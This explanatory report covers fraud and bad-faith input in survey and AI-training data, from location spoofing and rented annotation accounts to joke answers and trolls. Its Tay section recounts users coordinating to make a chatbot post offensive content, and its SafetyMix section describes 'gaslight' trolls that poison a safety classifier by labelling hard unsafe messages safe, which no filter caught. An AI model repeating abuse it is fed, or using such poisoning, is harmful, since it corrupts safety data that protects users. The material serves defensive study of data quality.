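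The Center found the same pattern when it compared three opt-in samples with three panels recruited at random. It asked 16 yes/no questions on subjects from smoking to workers' compensation. Young and Hispanic respondents in the opt-in samples were significantly more likely than others to say yes to ten or more, a combination that almost never occurs in real life. Very few people of any age did so in the random panels, so it is unlikely that young adults in general give such answers.

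In December 2023, *The Economist* and the polling company YouGov published an opt-in poll in which 20% of US adults under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center asked the question with the same wording and format in January 2024, using its own panel of people recruited by post. 5,140 adults answered, and 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same percentage as in every other age group.

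The poll was also far off on another question. It had 48% of young adults opposed to legal abortion in all or most cases, while the Center found 23% with the same question. The new survey still found some difference between the generations, with young adults less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist.

After YouGov examined its own data, its chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, told Undark that the survey team had relaxed its quality standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, and that about half of that group should have been excluded. By a rough calculation, this could explain the whole error. If half of the young respondents were sincere and 3% of those agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, then 37% of the bogus half would have had to agree to reach 20% overall, and the rest could have disagreed. For the abortion question, 73% of the bogus half would have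 had to agree.

Rivers defends opt-in polls by citing YouGov's record in elections. That record doesn't rule out the failure, because a poll can come close on the national vote and still be badly wrong about one age group. *The Economist* added an editor's note about the Center's findings in March 2024 but left the article unchanged.

### Workers who hide their country

Many tasks are open only to people in a certain country, often the United States. A survey website can look up a visitor's network address, which usually indicates the country the connection comes from. A worker abroad can get around this check by renting a computer in an American data centre and connecting through it, so the website records the data centre's address.

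In the summer of 2018, several researchers noticed a sudden drop in MTurk data quality and suspected bots. Moss and Litman, in *After the Bot Scare*, traced the suspicious answers to people who were hiding their location by connecting through data centres, and concluded that they were foreign workers, not bots. When they blocked the data centres, they got good data again. Their employer sells the blocking tool, but a group of political scientists reached much the same conclusion from their own past surveys.

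Political scientists checked the IP addresses from 38 MTurk surveys with nearly 25,000 respondents. All the surveys had asked for US workers with high approval ratings. At the peak in 2018, about 20% of respondents had used a rented server or a foreign address, and the figure had already passed 15% in April 2015. Among the workers whose real country was visible, the largest groups came from Venezuela (about 18%) and India (about 12%).

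In one of two follow-up surveys, 24% of respondents on rented servers and 32% of those with openly foreign addresses failed at least one quality check, compared with 3% of the rest. Some respondents also seemed to be trying to pass as Americans. Those with ordinary US addresses spent an average of 30 seconds on four questions testing knowledge of US politics, while those on rented servers spent 135 seconds and still got fewer right. The extra time suggests that they were looking up the answers.

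Word choice can suggest where a worker is located when the IP address does not. Researchers showed workers a picture of an eggplant, which speakers of Indian English call a "brinjal". A little over half of the people connecting through rented servers used that word. It suggests where they learned English but doesn't prove where they live, since an Indian engineer who has lived in Texas for ten years might use it too.

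Each kind of evidence supports a different claim about a contributor:

| Evidence | What it can indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Any attribute, including upbringing | A false answer costs nothing |
| Network address | The country of the connection | Rented servers and private networks hide it; travellers and emigrants appear foreign |
| Payment details | Where someone can receive money | Bank accounts outlast a move, and a worker may use another person's verified account |
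| Language | Where someone grew up or learned the language | Emigrants keep their vocabulary, and translation software can hide it |

Payment details are harder to fake than survey answers because the worker wants to be paid. But the person who receives the money may not be the one who did the work.

### Residence, citizenship and cultural background

"Nationality" can refer to citizenship, country of residence or the country where someone grew up. A woman who grew up in Nigeria, became a British citizen and now lives in Toronto has a Canadian network address and a British passport, but her sense of what is polite may owe more to Nigeria than to either country. She belongs in a sample meant to test whether a chatbot suits people in Canada, but not in one meant to record the values of people raised there, even though a location check would confirm that she is in Canada.

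Prolific has separate entries for country of birth, nationality and first language, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Researchers can use these to recruit the people they need, but each added condition shrinks the pool. The platform had 101,954 active workers in the United States and 12,785 in Canada. If 1% of the Canadian workers were born in a particular country, about 128 people would qualify, and the calculation for small groups would apply.

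Location checks can also exclude people who told the truth about their citizenship. The political scientists then tested a system that blocked foreign addresses and rented servers, and it turned away 85 of 406 workers. One worker complained, claiming to be a US citizen travelling abroad, which the researchers could not confirm. If the claim was true, the system identified the worker's location correctly but still excluded an American from a study of Americans' opinions.

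### Declared and inferred age in apps

When an app admits only adults, its birth date question is effectively a screener, and it is obvious which answers will pass. The reward for passing is access rather than money, so many teenagers have a reason to claim to be older. A false birth date stays in the account and goes into any dataset that uses it.

A company can instead infer age from behaviour, such as what people write about and when they are active, but some of its estimates will be wrong. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are minors who claimed to be adults. A program that flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults as under 18 would flag 900 minors and 450 adults, so a third of the flagged users would be adults. Minors would make up a little over 1% of the users it did not flag, compared with 10% of all users.

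This would be a clear improvement for a developer who wants data only from adults. It would be less useful for comparing age groups, because the mistakes are systematic. For example, a teacher who asks for help with homework exercises every evening might be mistaken for a pupil. If the program relies on the subject of the conversation, a later finding that young users talk a lot about school will partly reflect how the program classified them.

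To measure the error rate of such a program, the company needs some users whose real age it knows, for example because they have shown an identity document. Teenagers who are trying to hide their age are unlikely to volunteer for that group, so the program may make more mistakes with them than it did in testing.

### Preference datasets with demographic labels

Several research groups have collected preference data with information about the people who supplied it, so that others can study how preferences vary. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains feedback on language models from 1,500 people, along with their age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics. It labels ethnicity and religion as "self-reported". The paper describes its sample as large and diverse compared with earlier human feedback datasets, so it is an important source for comparing groups.

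Relying on self-reports is not necessarily a serious weakness. In the experiments by Sharpe Wessling and colleagues, almost everyone gave the same answer twice when it made no difference to their pay. People gain nothing by lying about their religion if a project asks only after admitting them. The risk of lying is greater when a project advertises for people of a certain age or from a certain country, and greater still when pay depends on the country, as it did in the five-country vendor project with 3,603 annotators.

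Honest mistakes can affect the smallest categories. In PRISM, 121 people described themselves as Hispanic or Latino and 21 as non-binary or of a third gender. If one in 200 of the other participants had picked each of these options by accident, about seven people in each group would be there by mistake. That would be 6% of the Hispanic or Latino group but a third of the non-binary or third-gender group.

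A follow-up project, *PRISM-X* (2026), brought back 530 of the original participants. Both samples skew towards younger, highly educated and White people, as the paper acknowledges, and it reports that the returning group was similar to the original one. White participants, for instance, made up 64.6% of the first sample and 63.4% of the second. This is evidence that people of different backgrounds returned at similar rates, but not that their descriptions of themselves were true, since anyone who made a false claim the first time would be counted under the same label again. The small groups also shrank, leaving 53 Hispanic participants and only five who were non-binary or of a third gender. A single wrong label in that last group would affect a fifth of its data.

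## False claims of expertise and borrowed accounts

Falsely claiming to be a doctor or a mathematician can pay far more than falsely claiming to own a dog. As chatbots improved, developers began paying for people who could spot a wrong dosage or a gap in a proof. AITraining.jobs found rates of up to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, twenty times the $15 median that US data workers reported to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Few people may earn the top rate, but even a fraction of the difference gives applicants a good reason to exaggerate their qualifications.

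False experts are also hard to recognize from their work. A developer hires chemists because its own staff cannot judge answers about chemistry, so it needs a second chemist to catch the first one's mistakes. And because real experts are rare, even a few false claims can make up a large share of the people who say they are experts, as with any small group.

### Credentials, skill and identity

Whether an "expert annotator" fits that description depends on three separate questions, and evidence on one is little help in answering the others.

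| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What this evidence misses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the credential real? | Confirmation from a university or a professional register | Whether the person is any good at this task, or is the one doing it |
| Does the person have the skill? | A test, or a sample of work that another expert grades | Whether someone else, or an AI, took the test |
| Is the account holder doing the work? | Identity checks that continue after sign-up | Whether the account holder knows the subject |

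A self-taught programmer may have the skill without the degree. A qualified doctor who lends her account to a cousin has a real credential and may have passed a skill test herself, but her cousin produces the labels. A Kenyan mathematician who works through an Italian's account may solve every problem correctly, but the dataset will record the solver as Italian.

### Scale AI and the "Bulba Experts"

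Scale AI supplies annotators to AI developers through platforms it owns, including Remotasks and Outlier. One of its programmes, "Bulba Experts", was meant to supply Google with specialists in various fields to train its AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a June 2025 report on the programme by *Inc.* magazine, which drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. According to the report, contributors swamped the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with work described in the documents as spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

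Readers need to know the subject to spot incorrect information, though not to spot gibberish. AI-generated reasoning, even when correct, is not the human expertise that Google was paying for. Scale advised supervisors to look for AI-generated reasoning with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text.

A former manager who reviewed work for Remotasks told *Inc.* that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. There were also too few reviewers, and the manager recalled that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to their team. Former contractors said many spammers still got paid, and some who lost access came back by disguising their location. Staff had instructions in memos and guidelines to turn away or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

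Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale's safeguards caught and removed spam "before anything goes to customers" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). His claim is about what Scale delivered, so Scale could still have received a great deal of spam. Landymore gives no figure for how much of it reached Google. A spam filter also would not solve the separate problem of missing degree checks, because a plausible but wrong physics answer from someone without a physics degree doesn't look like spam.

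### The trade in verified accounts

A worker who cannot get an account, or whose own account pays badly, can try to use someone else's. The reporters Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers went undercover for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts for annotation platforms. Outlier came up most often.

Before they can start work, new workers on these platforms typically give a name, address and phone number, then an identity document, tax details and a way to receive payment. Outlier bases pay on what is customary in each country, so an account registered in Spain is worth more than one registered in India. Some people buy such an account. In other cases, the owner keeps it, lets a "tasker" in a poorer country do the work, and splits the wages with them.

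In their first experiment, the reporters posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for Bartolome's personal details so that he could open an Outlier account in his name. He said he was getting ten false accounts a day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked for a photo of Bartolome's identity document, so they did not find out whether the account would have passed.

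The reporters then tried to buy an account. A seller offered one from the European Union for $70 and said that it paid $35 an hour. After they paid, he asked for another $30, which they also paid. When he asked for $50 more, they gave up, having lost $100 without getting an account. Some of this market is therefore a scam aimed at people who hope to work, and we cannot infer from the number of advertisements how many accounts are actually sold.

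In the second experiment, they posed as a Romanian account owner who would pay a tasker 40% of the earnings. An Indian man instead offered them access to an Indian account for $25. Six Kenyans were interested in tasking, and one said the Canadian whose account he was using gave him 50%. On an account that paid $35 an hour, a tasker at 40% would get $14 and the owner would get $21 without doing any of the work.

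One tasker sent images showing dates, project names and the network address through which he had used an Italian account. The images are better evidence than an advertisement, though they still come from a man looking for work. Another said he managed a team of taskers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he could not work out. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also said the company had begun to ban many more people.

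AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. The company did not answer directly. It said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work, and that it uses "real-time behavioral signals and fraud detection" and deactivates suspicious accounts.

Outlier can carry out all of these checks and still have borrowed accounts on its platform. An identity check at sign-up shows only that someone with a genuine document agreed to open the account. The owner can pass the check and later let someone else do the work. Location checks detect only some of the services that people use to fake their location.

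Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups that offered real or fake AI training accounts. Facebook removed about 40 of them for breaking its rules. The training companies prohibit resale, but duplicate and fraudulent accounts persist. People also trade accounts for other app-based work. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found 58 Facebook groups for buying, selling and renting ride-hailing and delivery accounts, and another 22 in a network linked to one administrator.

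A platform could repeat the identity check during the work, for example by asking for a new selfie at random times. This would make renting out an account less convenient, since the owner would have to be on call. It would also increase surveillance of honest workers, some of whom already have to install monitoring software. And an owner in front of the camera can still read out somebody else's answers.

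### What borrowed accounts do to the data

Collectors usually treat one account as one person. When several people share an account, its record mixes their work. If one careful annotator and three careless ones take turns using the same login, the account will look mediocre, and the developer has to keep or discard all their work together.

The opposite case, in which one person runs several accounts, can do more harm. If five accounts rate each answer and the developer takes the majority verdict, a person who controls three of those accounts decides every verdict. The three matching ratings will look like independent confirmation.

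How much a borrowed account affects the data depends on the task. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on where the person checking it lives. But if the developer wants to know which of two replies Canadians find more polite, even a skilled and conscientious tasker in Nairobi using a Canadian's account will give their own view of politeness instead of a Canadian's.

### Organised survey fraud

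In one US criminal case, executives of two companies that sold survey data are accused of organising the impostors themselves, whereas the platforms in the cases so far were trying to keep impostors out. On 15 April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, announced charges against eight people connected with the market research firms Op4G and Slice (*Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*). Each faces one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

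Ryan Stoudt's *Plea Agreement* (2025) in the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, gives the fullest account. Stoudt was a sales executive at Op4G and later became chief revenue officer at Slice. Both firms kept panels of paid survey-takers. Around 2014, several senior people at Op4G agreed to increase revenue by fabricating responses. They recruited employees, relatives and friends to take the same surveys repeatedly, called these people "ants", and gave each one an identification number. The ants lived in the United States, Serbia, India, Brazil and elsewhere.

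Clients used screening questions and threw out surveys finished too quickly or submitted repeatedly from one network address. These checks depend on the vendor being on the client's side. Here the vendor's own staff saw the questionnaire in advance and emailed the ants instructions for getting past the checks.

One email from March 2020 concerned a survey of adults with psoriasis or psoriatic arthritis. The target was 10,000 completed surveys, at $6 each, with quotas for four treatment histories, such as patients who had a prescription for a certain type of drug but never took it or tried to obtain it. Stoudt noted that the survey had no open-ended questions. A healthy person could therefore pass as a patient by choosing the right options.

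The conspirators sometimes mixed false responses with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". This makes fabrication much harder to detect, because the real responses keep the averages and spread of answers plausible. According to the plea agreement, Op4G and Slice billed clients more than $10 million for tainted work between 2014 and the beginning of 2025, and fabricated data helped generate about 90% of their revenue over the last six years.

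At least four of the eight defendants have pleaded guilty. U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* reports that Frank Hayden, Daniel Harriman and Stoudt did so in February and March 2026, and WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* (2026) reports that Frank Nappo followed in August. The court had scheduled sentencing for the first three in May and June 2026, but news reports from August mention no sentences. Stoudt accepted joint liability for at least $9.5 million in restitution. For the other four defendants, the charges remain allegations. Research Live's *Insights Association suspends memberships over survey fraud charges* reports that the Insights Association, an industry body, suspended the memberships of Slice and of SNWare, an international firm whose senior leader is among the accused.

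WZID reports at least 64 alleged victims, including Google, a children's hospital and several universities. The case concerns market research and academic surveys, and the court documents do not mention AI training. But a developer who buys labels from a vendor depends on that vendor in the same way.

According to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers*, a whistleblower, Kristen Tripphahn, exposed the scheme. She joined Op4G as chief operating officer in 2022 and discovered the fraud about six months later. By then it had been running for eight years despite the clients' checks.

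David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, hired Op4G in 2020 for a federally funded study of mindfulness. An FBI agent later told him that some of the company's data was real, but that nobody could say how badly his own was tainted. He discarded all of it and collected new data. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings held. Perhaps his original sample contained few fraudulent respondents, or perhaps they answered much as real participants would, but he could find out whether his findings held only by repeating the study. In June 2026, a journal retracted another study, on how social media supports young adults with cancer, after the researchers lost confidence in their conclusions.

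### Testing the skill itself

A developer that cares more about ability than diplomas can set a test. Unlike a degree check, a test admits the self-taught and catches graduates who have forgotten their subject. In *Do you really code?* (2021), Danilova and colleagues looked for short questions that programmers would find easy and other people would get wrong. An earlier case had shown the need for such questions, when only 33 of 129 people answered one correctly.

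They tried 16 questions. Some asked about basic concepts, such as what a compiler does (translate code into instructions a computer can run) or which value suits a Boolean (a variable that is either true or false). Others showed a few lines of code and asked what the code would return. The useful questions were those that nearly all programmers got right and most non-programmers got wrong.

On the crowdsourcing platform Clickworker, 42% of the workers who said they could program scored lower on a test than every programmer whose skill Danilova and colleagues had verified. Some of these workers may have been sincere, since a person who writes spreadsheet formulas might reasonably tick "programming". The threshold also makes the test look slightly more accurate than it is, because no one in the verified group can score below that group's lowest score, whereas a new group of programmers would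 probably include a few who do.

The number of questions and the pass mark determine both kinds of error. Suppose that each question has five options, that someone who guesses has a one in five chance, and that a real programmer slips up 3% of the time:

| Rule | Guessers who pass | Programmers who fail |
|---|---|---|
| One question, must be right | 20% | 3% |
| Four questions, all must be right | 0.2% | 11% |
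| Four questions, one mistake allowed | 2.7% | 0.5% |

Allowing one mistake lets in a few more guessers and saves most of the programmers whom the strict rule would turn away.

Impostors with money at stake can easily look up answers such as definitions instead of guessing. Danilova and colleagues therefore also paid people without programming skills to try to pass the screening questions, and examined time limits. A limit that gives a programmer enough time to answer but leaves little time to search makes cheating harder.

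Chatbots have largely removed this protection. They can define a compiler or trace a few lines of code in seconds, even from a photograph of the screen. Suppose that 50 programmers and 50 other people apply, and that 95% of the programmers pass the test. If only 5% of the others pass, then 95% of those admitted can program. If the others all use a chatbot and also pass 95% of the time, the developer admits 95 people and half of them cannot program, the same proportion as with no test. Harder questions don't help much, because many programmers will also fail the questions that a current model can't answer.

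An unsupervised quiz still stops people who make no effort, such as those who click at random. But to verify a skill, the developer now needs to watch the person use it, for example in a live interview where they explain their reasoning and answer follow-up questions. This takes an expert's time and verifies only the person interviewed. That person can later rent the account to someone who was never interviewed, or let an AI do the work.

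### The case for the workers

Some of the people who borrow accounts could do the work honestly if the platforms let them. Remotasks operated on a large scale in Kenya until it shut down there in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch met many Kenyan taskers and suggests that the shutdown may be the reason. They had learned the job, and demand for it continued elsewhere.

Country bans also hit many honest people. Suppose 1,000 people in a country have accounts and 200 of them, a very high share, are spammers. A ban removes those 200 along with 800 honest workers. Some of the 800 may then look for an account in another country, which makes such accounts more valuable and gives the sellers more customers.

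Differences in pay also give workers a reason to fake their location. An hour of the same task can earn far more through a Spanish account than through an Indian one. Companies can defend this by pointing to local wages and living costs, but it means that a false location can raise a worker's pay more than any amount of skill would. Paying the same rate everywhere for work that does not depend on location, such as checking proofs, would remove that incentive, but it would raise the buyer's costs and would not help people in excluded countries.

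Workers often cannot find out why they lost an account. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open. Some labelled individual workers as "cheating", and others listed people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned", so Scale knew that its filters produced false positives. A ban can cost an honest worker their income. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* covers accusations of "wage theft" against Scale.

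Some people share accounts informally, not as part of a criminal enterprise. Members of a family may take turns on one login, and migrants without the right to work sometimes use a friend's delivery account, in some cases for free. These motives affect how harshly a platform ought to treat the people involved, but they don't make the records accurate. Often the account owner takes half or more of the tasker's wages, and because the account is in the owner's name, the tasker has little recourse if the owner keeps the rest.

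## Trolls and joke answers

A troll gives wrong or offensive input on purpose, for amusement or to do harm. Careless contributors don't care whether their answers are true, and impostors lie mainly to get paid work. Trolls are often unpaid, so lower pay or a hidden entry requirement does little to discourage them.

### Jokers and saboteurs

Trolls include jokers, who give absurd answers without any plan, and saboteurs, who work out the right answer and reliably give the opposite.

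Suppose ten annotators mark a message as safe or unsafe, and six of them are honest and always right. If the other four are jokers who pick at random, about two of them will be right by chance, and the vote will typically be 8 to 2. If the four are saboteurs who always pick the wrong answer, the vote will be 6 to 4, and replacing an honest annotator with another saboteur would produce a tie. Saboteurs therefore do more damage to a simple vote, but a developer who could identify them could reverse their labels and use the corrected ones. Random labels are useless even if the developer can identify the jokers.

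Many trolls are hostile only some of the time. More than two thirds of the accounts behind extremely toxic posts on the discussion site Reddit write them only occasionally, according to earlier research cited in *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). Foote and colleagues invited people with recently removed toxic comments to talk to a chatbot, and only 21% of the conversations included some hostility. Only 12% of those invited responded, so the angriest people may have ignored the invitation.

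### Curious users and red-teamers

A user who insults a chatbot to see how it will react is harder to classify, because she is being deliberately offensive but also wants to learn something about the chatbot. If she rates its reply honestly, her rating is good data. If she gives a thumbs up to a racist reply because it made her laugh, she is reporting her real reaction, but the developer will read it as praise for a good answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that in two large collections of chats, toxicity was slightly higher where users gave positive feedback. Some of these users may have been pleased that the chatbot played along.

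Developers invite red-teamers to attack a model to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers may write worse things than a troll would, but the developer has asked for them. They would become trolls if they lied about the result, for example by marking a dangerous reply as safe. A filter that looks only for offensive language would remove red-teamers' honest work and miss sabotage that is politely worded.

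Meta faced this problem with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety program flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 60,000 of 228,000 conversations met this standard, which Xu and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. These conversations came from people testing the chatbot as well as people abusing it. Xu and colleagues consider both adversarial and ordinary conversations useful for training, since a chatbot also has to behave well when provoked.

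Hostile users of BlenderBot did not usually lie about the quality of its replies. Crowd workers who checked a sample of replies from the adversarial conversations rated 81% of those that users had liked as good, compared with 77% of those without feedback and 50% of those marked as inappropriate. If most hostile users had reversed their ratings, the crowd workers would have rated the liked replies lowest.

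### Joke answers in surveys of teenagers

The best evidence on jokers comes from school surveys. In Add Health, a large US study of adolescents, researchers gave students a questionnaire at school and also interviewed students at home. In *Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Nonadopted Adolescents*, Fan, Miller and colleagues (2002) compared the two and found that inconsistent answers had made adopted and non-adopted teenagers look more different than they were.

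MPR News' *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014) reports that 19% of the teenagers who claimed to be adopted were not, according to their parents. These teenagers also gave extreme answers to other questions. Without their answers, adopted teenagers no longer differed significantly from others in drug use, drinking or skipping school, and the researchers had to retract their paper. The article also reports that 99% of the 253 students who said they used an artificial limb were joking.

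A student's answer can also differ from a parent's because the student is confused by the question. A student with a stepfather, for instance, may understand "adopted" differently from the researchers. But confusion about one question would not explain extreme answers to the others.

Most school surveys are anonymous and don't include parents. Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, therefore looked for jokers in the survey answers alone. He calls young people who give extreme and potentially untruthful answers to several questions "mischievous responders". In outline, his method is:

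1. Choose rare answers that a joker might find funny and that should have nothing to do with the group under study, such as being extremely tall or having several children.
2. Count how many of these answers each respondent gives.
3. Check whether people who say they belong to the group give more of them than other people do.
4. Calculate the difference between the groups with and without the respondents who gave the most.

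He applied this to a 2012 survey of more than 11,800 students at 22 high schools in Wisconsin, using ten screening questions. About 2% of students gave three or more of the rare answers, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys*. The figure was 11.7% among students who said they were lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ) and 1.5% among those who said they were heterosexual.

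Removing this 2% cut the share of students who said they were transgender and reported frequent suicidal thoughts from more than 25% of that group to less than 1%. The LGBQ–heterosexual gap in frequent suicidal thoughts shrank by more than two thirds, and the gap between disabled and other students by more than 80%. According to AERA's *Study* (2014), a press release from the association that published the paper, potential jokers had also inflated the LGBQ–heterosexual gap in recent cocaine or crack use from 4 percentage points to 12.

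The smaller gaps are not necessarily the true ones. Blindness was one of the rare answers, so an honest blind student started one answer closer to removal. The filter also removed a much larger share of LGBQ students than of heterosexual students. If some of the LGBQ students it removed were sincere and had serious problems, the gap would now look too small. Robinson-Cimpian acknowledges that his method can flag honest people and miss jokers who give few rare answers. The method is better at showing how far a finding depends on a few unusual respondents than at establishing the true size of a gap.

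*Adolescents with same-sex interest* used a different combination of answers. It excluded students who complained about at least six of eight physical conditions at school, such as noise and poor chairs, and also said they brushed their teeth less than once a week. This removed 1.6% of boys and 0.4% of girls in one of its two samples. These answers could be jokes, but a depressed teenager in a run-down school might give them truthfully.

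Suspicion of jokers can also do harm. An article in The Conversation describes how a published comment about jokers in Add Health discouraged other researchers from using the study's data on gay and bisexual teenagers, which had helped to establish the need for support programmes. Robinson-Cimpian, who now publishes as Joseph Cimpian, has since qualified his view. According to the summary of a talk he gave for the Institute for Social Research, potentially invalid respondents inflate some LGBQ–heterosexual gaps but not all. For a later study, described in NYU Steinhardt's *Mischievous Responders*, he and his colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance. Without such a plan, a researcher could try several filters and report the one that gives the most convenient gap.

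### How a few jokers create a gap

Suppose 10,000 students take a survey, and 300 of them belong to a minority. In both the minority and the majority, 5% of sincere students have used a certain drug. The majority also includes 100 jokers, 80 of whom claim to have used the drug.

If the jokers report their backgrounds truthfully, they barely change the results. The majority's rate rises to 560 out of 9,700, or 5.8%, while the minority's stays at 5%.

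If all 100 jokers also claim to belong to the minority, the minority appears to have 400 members. Fifteen real members and 80 jokers report using the drug, so the minority's apparent rate is 95 out of 400, or about 24%, compared with 5% for the majority. The jokers, who make up 1% of the sample, have created a 19-point gap between two groups that behave the same way.

Someone who pretends to belong to a minority may answer the question about drugs sincerely. Jokers do more damage because they tend to claim both minority membership and drug use. If a filter caught 80 of the 100 jokers, including 64 who claim drug use, 31 of the remaining 320 apparent minority members would still report using drugs. That is almost 10%, about twice the true rate.

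### Microsoft's Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. Within hours, Tay was repeating users' offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The company took Tay offline after 16 hours, and its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised on 25 March (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

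*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. This fits only part of what happened, because a chatbot can repeat an insult without learning from it. An earlier Microsoft chatbot, Xiaoice, had already talked with 15 million people in China, but that experience had not prepared the company for Twitter's users.

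### SafetyMix: suspicious labels and suspicious users

In 2022, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested ways to learn from users when some of them are trolls. Their paper, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, introduced a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which a small language model learns to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Crowd workers had written the messages for earlier researchers, who asked them to make half of the collection difficult and adversarial. Ju and colleagues knew the correct labels and added false ones to imitate several types of troll.

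Each experiment used 200 training messages, with about ten per simulated user. Half of the users were trolls and the rest were "helpers" who labelled everything correctly.

Ju and colleagues used cross-validation to find suspicious labels. They divided the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this until every label had a prediction from a classifier that had not been trained on it. They could then discard each label that disagreed with its prediction, or count the disagreements for each user and discard everything from users with too many. They also combined the two methods, discarding the worst users first and then the suspicious labels from the remaining users.

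The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on clean test messages. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Type of troll | Behaviour | No filter | Discard labels | Discard users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All users are helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Standard | Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% |
| Master | Reverses 80% of labels on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% |
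| Lazy | Labels 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| Safe | Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Unsafe | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| Gaslight | Sends difficult unsafe messages and marks them safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that user-level methods work best, but against the standard troll, discarding users alone did worse than discarding labels alone. Those trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly, so discarding them also removed good examples, and the training set was too small to lose those. Even a filter that removed exactly the right examples left an error rate of 8%, and the combined method came close to that.

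Looking at a user's labels together helps because trolls tend to give false labels repeatedly. Suppose the classifier disagrees with 20% of correct labels and 80% of false ones, and therefore with 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of a standard troll's. A single disagreement is weak evidence of trolling, since helpers' labels produce many too. But if each person gives ten labels, only about 3% of helpers will have five or more disagreements, compared with 94% of trolls.

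Another method, Soft PURR, uses a person's record without banning anyone. It scores each label by combining the classifier's probability for that label with the average probability for the user's other labels. Suppose the two parts count equally and a label has a probability of 0.55. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is about 0.73. If they average 0.2, it is about 0.38, and the filter might discard the label. A good record can therefore protect an honest person who disagrees with the classifier once. Soft PURR reduced the error rate to 15% with standard trolls and did no damage when everyone was a helper.

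The filters still made many mistakes. With standard trolls, the combined method caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it discarded were false positives. With gaslight trolls, no filter improved on ordinary training. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data contained no difficult unsafe messages with correct labels, so nothing contradicted the trolls' labels and the classifier learned them.

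Ju and colleagues also tested Soft PURR on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. It identified poor messages better than a method that judged each message separately. This supports the idea that bad behaviour clusters by user, although the test was about offensive messages rather than false labels. The error rates in the table come from invented trolls and a small model, so they are little evidence of how well these filters would protect a current chatbot.

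### Using consistent trolls as evidence

Ilagan's *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) objects that cross-validation takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a language model several times just to clean the data. Cross-validation also needs most of the data to come from honest respondents. If trolls outnumber helpers and agree with one another, the classifier learns from the trolls and flags the helpers.

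His alternative comes from essay grading, where several teachers grade each essay and some are stricter than others. He has several users label each message and fits a latent class model, a statistical model that sorts items into hidden groups. The model uses only the labels, not the message text. It divides the messages into two clusters and estimates how often each user marks messages in each cluster as safe, adjusting the clusters and estimates until they fit the labels well.

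The model can use a troll's labels if they are consistent. If someone who is wrong 95% of the time marks a message as safe, the odds are 19 to 1 that it is unsafe, assuming safe and unsafe messages are equally common. Ilagan therefore keeps the trolls' data.

One test of the latent class model used 200 messages and 50 simulated users, with five users labelling each message. In one experiment, 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, while the helpers made mistakes 5% of the time. Each label had a 14% chance of being right, so a majority vote among five users would be right for about 2% of messages. The model was still highly accurate. When the trolls answered at random instead, it did badly and was sometimes worse than a majority vote, because most of the labels contained almost no information.

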